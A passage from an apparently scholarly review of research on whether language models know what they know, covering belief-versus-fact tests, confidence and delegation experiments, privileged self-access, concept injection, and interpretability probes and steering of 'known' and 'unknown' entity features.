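Transparency works only in the first person. To find out whether Mary expects a war, one has to ask her. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 15 language models could distinguish what someone believes from what is true. One task had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said so. The models confirmed the belief 92.1% of the time when X was true but only 54.4% when X was false. When the false belief belonged to a third person, the models were right about 81% of the time. The paper also found that models did not firmly grasp that knowledge, unlike belief, requires truth. For example, Mary can believe, but not know, that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

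The published version covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. With third-person beliefs, falsehood reduced accuracy by 15.5% in older models and 1.6% in newer ones. Whether a belief was false therefore made little difference to newer models when it was Mary's, but still made a large difference when it was the user's.

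Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, investigated why. They gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models, replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions. The gap between true and false claims was 28 percentage points for "believe", rose to 50 for "vaguely remember", and reversed for "seriously doubt". In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of the responses checked whether the claim was true, which was not the question. On false claims, these responses were right 25.1% of the time and the others 75.8%. Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence that required or forbade fact-checking, with these results for false claims:

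| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Much of the weakness is thus confusion about the task, which a single instruction can reduce, though accuracy on false claims stays well short of perfect. The models behave as if they were applying Evans's procedure to the wrong person. When a user asks "Do I believe X?", they answer by considering whether X is true. Nguyen and Salim did not test the strongest closed models. A related skill also appears to improve with size. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which larger models were more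 sensitive to what a person in a described situation would know.

These experiments concern other people's beliefs, so they can't show directly whether a model knows its own epistemic state. But the distinction they test matters for self-knowledge, because a model that represents itself as possibly mistaken has to distinguish what it is inclined to answer from what is true.

### Whether apparent metacognition is only imitation

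Models learned to write about knowledge and doubt from people who were describing themselves. A sceptic can build an argument on this:

1. The text from which models learn contains countless passages in which people assess their own knowledge, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1911."
2. Training rewards a model for producing such passages where a person would have written them, whatever state the model itself is in.
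3. So when a model writes "I'm not sure", the explanation lies in those passages and in the states of the people who wrote them, not in the model's own state.
4. A report expresses self-knowledge only if it depends on the state it reports.
5. Therefore a model's apparent metacognition is reproduced human text.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, defends a claim close to the third step, but about information in general. On this view, models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, without grasping the reasons for it.

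Some experimental support comes from a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies that one believes it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences. At first the models appeared to understand what was wrong. They ranked the sentences between ordinary ones and contradictions, as people do. They also accepted the sentences far more often, by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning switched on, when an imaginary speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and then adding her own comment.

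The researchers then asked the models which sentences they could say in various situations and, separately, which situations a speaker of each sentence could be in. The answers were inconsistent. The models would say only "It isn't raining" in the situation of someone whose evidence shows that it is raining but who believes that it isn't, yet they attributed Moore's sentence to a speaker in that same situation. In two model families, more than 89% of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were applying a remembered rule instead of reasoning about the speaker.

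A functionalist about metacognition will reject the third step of the sceptic's argument, because how a system learned certain words doesn't settle what now causes it to use them. Children also learn words for doubt from others. In one experiment that Proust discusses, researchers first taught children aged three to five which words went with their feelings of uncertainty. The children's reports then followed the same pattern as their decisions to skip, so they were using the learned words to report their own uncertainty.

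The second step is also incomplete, because developers can train models on more than human text. For example, Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) predictor on each model's own success rate, which no human author had written down. The predictor may have tracked how difficult questions are in general, but that is a different objection from saying it imitated human text. The Moore's paradox experiment concerned an imaginary speaker's beliefs. It gives good reason not to treat fluent talk about belief as evidence of monitoring, but it does not show whether models monitor themselves in other ways.

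Singh and colleagues would add that functional success doesn't justify a stronger phrase such as "introspective awareness". The functionalist can agree, but still has to show that a model's reports depend on its state. The wording of the reports can't show this, because a model that merely imitated human text would also write "I'm not sure". A better test would take two copies of a model, train only one on a fact the model lacks, and ask both about it. If only the untrained copy reported that it didn't know, the human text that both copies had learned from could not explain the difference.

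## Whether models judge themselves or only the question

Training one of two identical copies on a missing fact would show whether "I don't know" depends on a model's own state, but this is slow for one fact and hardly practical for thousands. A faster method is to compare existing models. Their training texts overlap but are not the same, so each model should know some things that the others don't. If models judge their own knowledge, their confidence should differ on the questions that only some of them can answer.

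Alternatively, a model that replies "I probably don't know this" to the question about the fever plant may have picked up only on the local plant name from a rural region and the fact that few sources cover such things. A librarian who had never used the model could make the same guess. *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found that external signals of difficulty were the main influence on how models assessed themselves, and that reflection alone had no significant effect.

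The difference matters for systems that send each question to whichever model reports the most confidence. This makes sense only if each model's confidence reflects its own ability to answer the question. If all the models are estimating the question's general difficulty instead, the system will favour whichever one tends to report the highest confidence.

### Twenty models on the same questions

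Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, ran the most direct comparison. By individuated metacognition they mean a model's item-by-item assessment of its own capabilities, made without exercising them, that is specific to the model and goes beyond any signal that models share. They tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks:

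- SQuAD, general-knowledge questions originally written about Wikipedia passages
- MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic fields
- LegalBench, legal reasoning
- MATH, mathematics problems
- Omni-MATH, olympiad-level mathematics
- SciCode, scientific programming

Before attempting a question, each model had to answer yes or no to whether it could solve the question without extra material that it knew existed but could not see. For SQuAD, the extra material was the Wikipedia passage. On every benchmark except LegalBench, when a model had solved a question with the extra material, the researchers also asked whether it could have done so without it.

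Moran and Whiting first measured how far each pair of models agreed about which questions they could answer. They used the tetrachoric correlation because ordinary correlation can understate agreement when one model says yes more often than the other. Suppose 100 questions are ranked from easy to hard, and one model says it can answer the easiest 40 while another says it can answer the easiest 80. Both models' answers fit the same ranking, but the ordinary correlation between them is only 0.41. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each model has a hidden, continuous level of confidence and says yes whenever that level passes the model's own threshold. It estimates the correlation between the hidden levels, which is 1 in this example because the second model says yes to every question the first does.

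The correlations between all pairs of models form a table. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying scales that could have produced it, and calculates how much of the variation each scale explains. If models differ only in their thresholds, one scale will explain most of the variation. If each model has knowledge of its own abilities, the variation will be spread over many scales. Random noise would also spread the variation out, so the researchers shuffled each model's answers among the questions 100 times, keeping its number of yes answers the same. They counted a scale as real only if it explained more of the variation than the corresponding scale did in nearly all of the shuffled tables.

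On SQuAD, one scale explained about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the next explained far less. MMLU-Pro also had one dominant scale, and LegalBench had two that stood out from the noise. On these factual and legal questions, models mostly agreed on which questions were hard and differed in how readily they answered yes. Models that answered yes more often than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest. Google's Gemini models were the most overconfident family. The mathematics and programming benchmarks had no such simple structure. Their data also violated an assumption of the method, so Moran and Whiting treat those factor results as exploratory.

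A shared scale could still be the right one, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On SQuAD, a single scale explained about 68% of the variation in their performance. The researchers tested whether the confidence scale matched the performance scale by correlating each question's position on the two. On SQuAD the correlation was 0.59, but it fell to 0.23 when they kept only contentious questions, for which 10% to 90% of the models were right and 10% to 90% said yes. The same restriction lowered the correlation from 0.21 to zero on MATH and from 0.43 to 0.08 on Omni-MATH.

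Some of this fall is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest cases from a dataset tends to weaken a correlation. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the general population. One correlation, for the after-the-fact question on MATH, also hardly fell (from 0.36 to 0.34). But 0.23 is a weak correlation, and contentious questions are where users most need to know which model to trust.

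### When one model is more confident than another

Factor analysis leaves some variation unexplained, and individual self-knowledge could account for some of it. Moran and Whiting therefore compared models two at a time. For every question, they subtracted one model's confidence from the other's, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and did the same with performance. They then calculated Kendall's τ (tau) between the two lists of differences. It is positive if the more confident model tends to do better, negative if it tends to do worse and zero if there is no relationship. Subtraction removes whatever the models share, so a question that both find too hard contributes nothing.

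The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are very small, but too high to be chance. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement with its own result. This leaves every model exactly as good at judging itself, but the models are no longer compared on the same question, so shared difficulty doesn't cancel out. Except on MATH, τ was much higher in the shuffled data than in the real data. Most of the information in a model's confidence about its own success was therefore also present in other models' confidence.

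Even the small remainder may not be self-knowledge. If a weak model always answers no and a strong model often answers yes, the strong model is the more confident one whenever their confidence differs. It is also usually more likely to be right, even though the weak model hasn't assessed any question. If differences in general ability explain the remainder, it should disappear between models of equal accuracy, and it did on every benchmark except MATH.

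On MATH, the signal came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. The median τ in these mixed pairs was 0.129, while pairs of two models of the same kind showed no significant signal. Moran and Whiting read the reasoning models' responses and found that the models often solved the problem before stating their confidence. They exclude this as a workaround because their definition requires a model to judge an ability without using it.

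People can disagree about whether trying a question first should count as self-knowledge, but the results for pairs of reasoning models are a problem either way. If both models try a question and one gets it wrong, that model's confidence ought to fall. It didn't, perhaps because a wrong solution often looks as complete as a right one.

### Doubts that don't reach the verdict

The models' reasoning contained information that their yes-or-no judgements did not reflect. Moran and Whiting chose one model of middling accuracy and confidence for each benchmark, and two for SQuAD, and asked each for the same judgement 20 times. They compared how well three predictors separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones: the share of yeses in its 20 judgements, the average judgement of all the models, and a simple statistical classifier. The classifier counted surface features of the question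 and of the text that the model wrote while judging its confidence, such as "maybe", "wait", "stuck" and the number of digits. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, of each predictor and of a version of the classifier given only the question.

| Benchmark and model | Model's own judgements | All models' average | Classifier: question only | Classifier: question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
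| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The average of all the models' judgements predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgements did in every row except MMLU-Pro, where they were level. Averaging cancels out individual errors, so a single model may still have some information particular to itself. But polling 20 models is a better way to predict whether GPT-4o will solve a mathematics problem than asking GPT-4o 20 times.

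On LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro, a classifier that counted words in a model's reasoning was better than the model's own judgement at predicting whether it would answer correctly. A model might write "wait" and "maybe" several times and still conclude that it can solve the problem. The comparison was slightly unfair, because the classifier learned from a record of right and wrong answers while the model had no feedback. Still, the reasoning contained information that the question alone did not, most clearly on LegalBench, where Gemini Flash's own judgements were no better than chance.

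The main weakness of the experiment is the yes-or-no format. A model that is 55% confident and one that is 95% confident will both answer yes, so the format hides a difference that might be the individual part. In the comparison of 20 models, each model answered each question once, at a setting that always picks the most probable word, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one. Moran and Whiting chose the yes-or-no format because some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, and because models from different companies use percentage scales differently, which would have distorted the comparison. They also concede that some benchmark questions are ambiguous, particularly without their original context. A question that makes no sense without its passage is hard for every model, so such questions would make the shared scale look more important than it is.

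Their title therefore overstates their result. They found no significant individuated metacognition in what models state when they have to answer yes or no.

### Games that don't ask for confidence

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tests models' self-knowledge through their behavior, without asking them to state how confident they are. It adapts experiments in which animals can decline a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model and an imaginary teammate first go through 50 questions, and the model learns which ones the teammate got right. For each new question, the model then either answers or hands the question to the teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it knows and delegate the rest.

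The 17 models, from six companies, answered difficult science questions and obscure factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Ackerman had first given each model all the questions without a teammate to establish which ones it could answer.

A model could also do well by delegating the questions that look hard. To account for this, Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what other variables explain. The controls included the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, the proportion of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. When a model's probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

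After these corrections, many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before, but the relationship was weak. The highest partial correlation for any model on any set of questions was 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the remaining variation in that model's choices, and few models showed an effect on all four sets.

Correctness is a demanding standard, because a model might sense its own uncertainty perfectly and still be confidently wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of each model's earlier answer, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads the probability across several. On the multiple-choice questions, the partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models can't read their output probabilities while they are deciding, so Ackerman infers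 that an earlier internal signal may influence both the probabilities and the decision.

Misleading cues often influenced delegation as much as the model's own uncertainty did, or more. Several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at answering them. Across all models and question sets, nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so models were delegating questions they could have answered. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team scored higher than its stronger member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones.

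In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a multiple-choice or short-answer question again. It learns that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was, and must choose a different one. Knowing how hard the question is doesn't reveal the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Some answers change just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman compared the results with a version that described the earlier answer as "lost in transmission" rather than wrong.

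Many models changed their answers more often when they learned they had been wrong, but at most half as often as they should have. They might also have changed their answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to their decisions. Each of these strategies would produce a different pattern of answers. Random choices, for example, would be right no more often than chance, while a model that knew its first choice would tend to move to its second. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced results on both sets of questions that none of the alternatives could explain.

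If a model works out its earlier answer and avoids it, it should fail mainly when it isn't sure what it would have said. But Ackerman found that models changed their answers more when they were uncertain. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary report on the two games with fewer models, found the opposite relationship, so it is hard to conclude much from either result. The report and the paper found effects of similar size in the Delegate Game. The report's highest score, without controls for surface difficulty, was 0.32 on a scale where 1 means delegating exactly the questions the model would get wrong.

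### Whether the findings conflict

Moran and Whiting found no significant self-knowledge and Ackerman found a little, but they used different baselines. Ackerman tested whether a model's choices depend on more than the visible difficulty of a question. Moran and Whiting tested whether a model's judgements contain anything that other models' judgements lack.

Two models that never learned about the trial of the fever plant may each search their memory, in whatever sense a model does, find nothing and decline to answer. Ackerman's method would credit both models, because their choice depends on an internal signal and not only on the wording of the question. Moran and Whiting's analysis would not separate this behaviour from the shared scale, because both models decline and are right to. A third model that had learned about the trial could disagree with them by answering, but such cases are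 fairly rare when models learn from much the same text. A shared scale is therefore compatible with each model consulting its own state.

It is equally possible that Ackerman's positive results reflect less self-knowledge than they seem to. The controls accounted for how hard a question looks and, for some models, for an estimate of what educated people would know, but not for how hard the question is for other language models. A model that had learned from its training text what chatbots tend to get wrong could pass the test without assessing its own knowledge. In slides for the conference, Ackerman (2026) acknowledges that the game can't fully eliminate surface cues or rule out that post-training taught models facts about their own knowledge.

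The form of the judgement may also matter. Models have many human examples of self-description to copy when they say "I can solve this", but fewer examples of handing a question to a teammate in an unfamiliar game. The yes-or-no format can't explain the disagreement by itself, since answering or delegating is also a choice between two options. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to add other models' results to Ackerman's controls, or have Moran and Whiting's 20 models play the Delegate Game.

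### Whether an outsider predicts a model's mistakes as well

A more direct test is to compare a model's reports about itself with another model's reports about it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) counts a model as introspecting only if access to its own state lets it report on that state better than another model with the same outside information. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access.

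Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the usual version of the test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's responses. The first model predicted them better. Since both models had the same evidence, the first must have had another source of information. But its advantage was mostly limited to simple tasks, and it could have gained it just by working out its answer to the hypothetical question, which Singh and colleagues don't count as introspection.

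Later tests have mostly found that models have no advantage in judging themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they and each other would respond if a prompt were different. Each model judged claims about the other as accurately as the other model judged claims about itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) addressed the worry that such training might hide any privileged access models have to themselves. It had five models predict their own and one another's correctness without any such training, and they were not consistently better at predicting their own.

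Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested a wider range of models' predictions about their own behavior, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. A model that changes its answer 5% of the time could score 95% by always predicting no change, so they compared each model with a dummy predictor that uses only the model's overall habits. Models did better than the dummy overall but made elementary mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, a short misleading addition to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted no change. Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three families of open models. Tests across models gave no clear evidence that the improvement came from privileged access, so the models may have learned more about how language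 models behave in general.

Most of these comparisons average over all questions, which would largely hide any private information a model has about its own knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of small models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. One model can therefore predict another's mistakes quite well from its own. If a model does have private information, it can show only on the questions where one model is right and the other is wrong.

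Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer would be right. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they compared a probe that used the model's own activity with probes that used another model's activity on the same question. Over all questions, using the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the probe that used the model's own activity did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics questions, it had no advantage even where the models disagreed.

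The 5% may overstate how much a model's activity reveals about its own success. On these questions, any sign that the other model knows the answer pushes the outside probe toward the wrong prediction, which accounts for part of the gap. But this could happen only if the other model's activity carried information about its own success, so the result still supports the conclusion that, in factual recall, models differ internally in ways that track what each of them knows. This is the best evidence so far against the view that the signals reflect only shared difficulty. It is also consistent with Moran and Whiting's results, because a model may contain a weak signal about its own knowledge that doesn't affect its final yes or no.

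### What models believe about their own ability

Recent models seem to lack even an accurate general picture of themselves, which a model could have while still misjudging single questions. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments with the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Chat services normally supply a model's name in hidden instructions. Without these, the models identified their family but not their version or their tier, such as Claude Opus or the less capable Claude Haiku. When asked to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar figures, although Fable is far ahead.

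Recent models tended to underestimate themselves. Being able to use the web and write code to test their abilities barely changed their estimates, and most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a model released later. Variengien suggests that models form their picture of themselves largely from text about earlier models, and much less from their own behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe a compatible result from another study, in which leading models predicted their success on tasks better than chance, but no more accurately on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

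If Variengien is right, a model's estimate of its own abilities reflects what models like it could do a year or two ago. Moran and Whiting reached a similar view from their data, that models know what language models as a class can do but understand little about their own particular abilities. Underestimating general ability is a separate error from misjudging which questions are harder, so a model might say too often that it can't answer and still rank questions correctly by difficulty.

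### Noticing an injected concept

Much of the recent debate about introspection concerns a different ability, whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. In concept injection, researchers record the activity pattern a concept produces in a model, add that pattern while the model is doing something unrelated, and ask whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude models sometimes detected these injections and seldom reported one when there was none. The method avoids the difficulty with question wording because the text doesn't reveal whether researchers have added a concept.

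Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detected the injection itself. They repeated the experiment with open models and added trials in which they left the model's activity unchanged and instead told it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell the cases apart, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

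The same study examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activity as they read short descriptions of behaviour, some of it unethical. The models did well, but the labels also followed the meaning of the sentences, so a model could have learned to predict them from the text alone. Singh and colleagues removed the connection with meaning by retraining the classifier behind the labels on randomly assigned categories. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

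Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of concept-injection research and repeated several experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. The most plausible candidates for genuine introspection are models that only their developers can examine fully.

Even a clear success with concept injection would reveal little about how a model would handle the fever plant question. Concept injection tests whether a model has access to something present in its current processing. A model that never learned the trial's result has no such pattern to notice, and would have to register that a search of its memory had found nothing. A model could detect every injected concept and still invent the trial's result, or detect none and still decline to answer whenever it lacked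 a fact.

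## Signals of knowing inside the model, and what training changes

If a model answers one question and declines another because it lacks a fact, something inside it must differ between the two cases. Ackerman inferred from models' delegation choices that such a signal exists, and Ashuach and colleagues found faint traces of one in small models. Neither result shows what the signal represents. A model that reacts only to an unfamiliar plant name could produce much the same traces as one that has searched for a fact and not found it.

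### Probes, features and steering

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it holds a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and each layer adjusts the list before passing it on. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a property of the text, such as being in French, consistently moves the point in one direction, they call it the property's direction.

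To build a probe, the kind of classifier that Ashuach and colleagues trained, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. They then fit the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups, though the model may not use it.

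A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions in a model's activations without labeled data. It learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of directions from a very large dictionary, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions, usually called features, match something a person can name.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is working,

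x_new = x + α × d

where x is the list of activations, d is the direction and α sets the strength, and then see whether the output changes. Concept injection is steering followed by a question about whether the model noticed.

### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to study two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped those in between. For each autoencoder feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

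Some features were active almost only on one group, and the best of them showed this pattern for all four kinds of entity. In the smaller model, an "unknown" feature responded to the invented names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" (as a Beatles song), and another feature responded to the real names. The "unknown" feature was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

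Steering with these features changed whether the model answered. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined some of them without any intervention. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

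The push was about twice the size of the activations themselves, and a push that strong might produce behaviour that never occurs naturally. A further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction when it declines. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

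The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before post-training taught it to decline questions, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Apparently, pretraining had already built a signal for recognised names, and post-training connected it to saying "I don't know". The signal also affects recall, since strengthening the "unknown" direction weakened the components that normally retrieve facts about a name and carry them to the end of the prompt.

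In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku strengthen or suppress one another and found a related mechanism. Features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. The model therefore answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

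The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people. The researchers proposed that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model could not recall which papers he had written.

### A famous person and an obscure fact

A user might ask a model which sport Michael Jordan played and then ask who taught him in second grade. The name is equally familiar both times, so a signal of familiarity isn't enough for the model to answer the first question and decline the second. The model needs a signal that it knows the particular fact.

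A signal could also indicate how much information the model is missing. If the model lacks the name of Jordan's teacher, it is missing one detail about a man it has a lot of information on, but if it lacks the birthplace of a 1950s minor-league player, it probably lacks nearly everything else about him too. The user should then also distrust whatever the model has said about the minor-league player's career.

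Ferrando and colleagues' main features are best interpreted as signals of familiarity with a name. A model reads from left to right, so its activations at the last token of a name can't depend on which fact the question asks for, unless the question has already specified it. The researchers also excluded entities that fell between known and unknown, which removed many of the cases that would distinguish recognising a name from knowing the fact. They report other features that resemble uncertainty and predict wrong answers, and these may come closer to signalling whether the model knows the fact. They caution that recognising entities doesn't necessarily imply any other kind of self-knowledge.

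The distinction matters for the fever plant, which might be a garden flower that people grow all over the world but use as medicine in only one region. The model would have seen its name thousands of times in planting guides and seed catalogues, but hardly ever beside the word "fever". A familiarity signal would then encourage the model to answer even though it had seen almost nothing about the plant's medicinal use.

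*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares models whose abilities were limited in different ways, including by smaller size, degraded memory, shortened reasoning and less precise weights. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory produced much more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answering from supplied evidence. The result is consistent with the idea that recognising a subject encourages a model to answer whether or not it knows the fact. It would also fit Koriat's account of people, in which fragments that come to mind strengthen the feeling of knowing even when they are wrong. But deliberately damaged memory may not behave like memory that was incomplete from the start.

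Familiarity also affects which statements a model accepts as true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 open models by placing 100 statements about things that don't exist before a question about a real fact. Some statements came from well-known fiction, such as "the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The unfamiliar statements generally made models withdraw more of the true claims they had previously accepted, often more than half. Both kinds of statement describe things that aren't real, so their truth can't explain the difference. The claims that models tended to withdraw included ones involving ambiguity, technical terms or obscure concepts.

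### How often a fact appears

How often a fact appears in a model's training text strongly influences whether the model can recall it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that contained both halves of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris". By late in training, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. The correlation was weak early on but had become strong by about 125 billion tokens of training.

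This high correlation describes the overall trend, but many individual facts are exceptions. For each language, the researchers found the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English the threshold was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts overall, so always predicting recall would have been nearly as accurate.

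In Chinese, the dividing line was 502 documents and the rule was right 75% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were facts that the model recalled even though they fell below the line. The researchers attribute these successes largely to transfer from English, where the same facts were common, though only some kinds of fact transferred, mostly those involving names.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked how frequency affects the way a model holds facts. For some relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, one simple formula approximates the model's whole computation:

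o ≈ W × s + b

Here s is the model's representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is its representation of the answer, such as "trumpet". The same W and b map Cat Stevens to "guitar". To test how well the formula captured a relation, the researchers used it to edit the model's representation of a subject and counted how often the model then gave the intended new answer. For example, they might edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model said he played the guitar.

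They compared the success rate with counts from the training text for 25 relations, using two sizes of OLMo and an older model, GPT-J. In the OLMo models, the success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together, but only at 0.66 with the frequency of the subject and 0.59 with that of the answer. The formula worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo. It didn't matter whether the model reached this number early or late in training.

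These results help distinguish familiarity with a name from knowledge of a fact. How often "Miles Davis" appears near "trumpet" matters more than how famous the name is. However, the correlations compare whole relations, so they don't show whether a model knows a particular obscure fact about one musician.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to work backwards. Given how well these formulas worked for facts involving a term such as "The Beatles", it estimated how often the term had appeared in training text. The estimates were approximate, but much better than estimates based only on the language model's answer probabilities and accuracy. The method also worked for a language model that had different training text and had not been used to train the statistical model.

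Of the signals discussed so far, this one comes closest to measuring how large a gap in a model's knowledge is. A model's internals contain information about how much of its training text covered a subject, and someone with access to the weights can recover it even if the developer has not published the text. But producing the estimate takes outside researchers and elaborate calculations, and there is no evidence that a model makes a similar estimate when it answers. The estimate also covers only the training text. A plant that appears there five times could be described in many reports in a regional archive, or in none anywhere.

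### When the label comes from the prompt

The name given to a direction can overstate what the experiment showed. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for six "functional metacognitive states" in five models: awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, effort, the expertise of the audience, and intentionality. They added one of two openings to the same question. For self-assessed capability, one opening told the model it was a mathematical expert with years of experience, and the other told it that it was a small model that often makes mistakes. They then used a probe to identify from the activations which opening the model had read.

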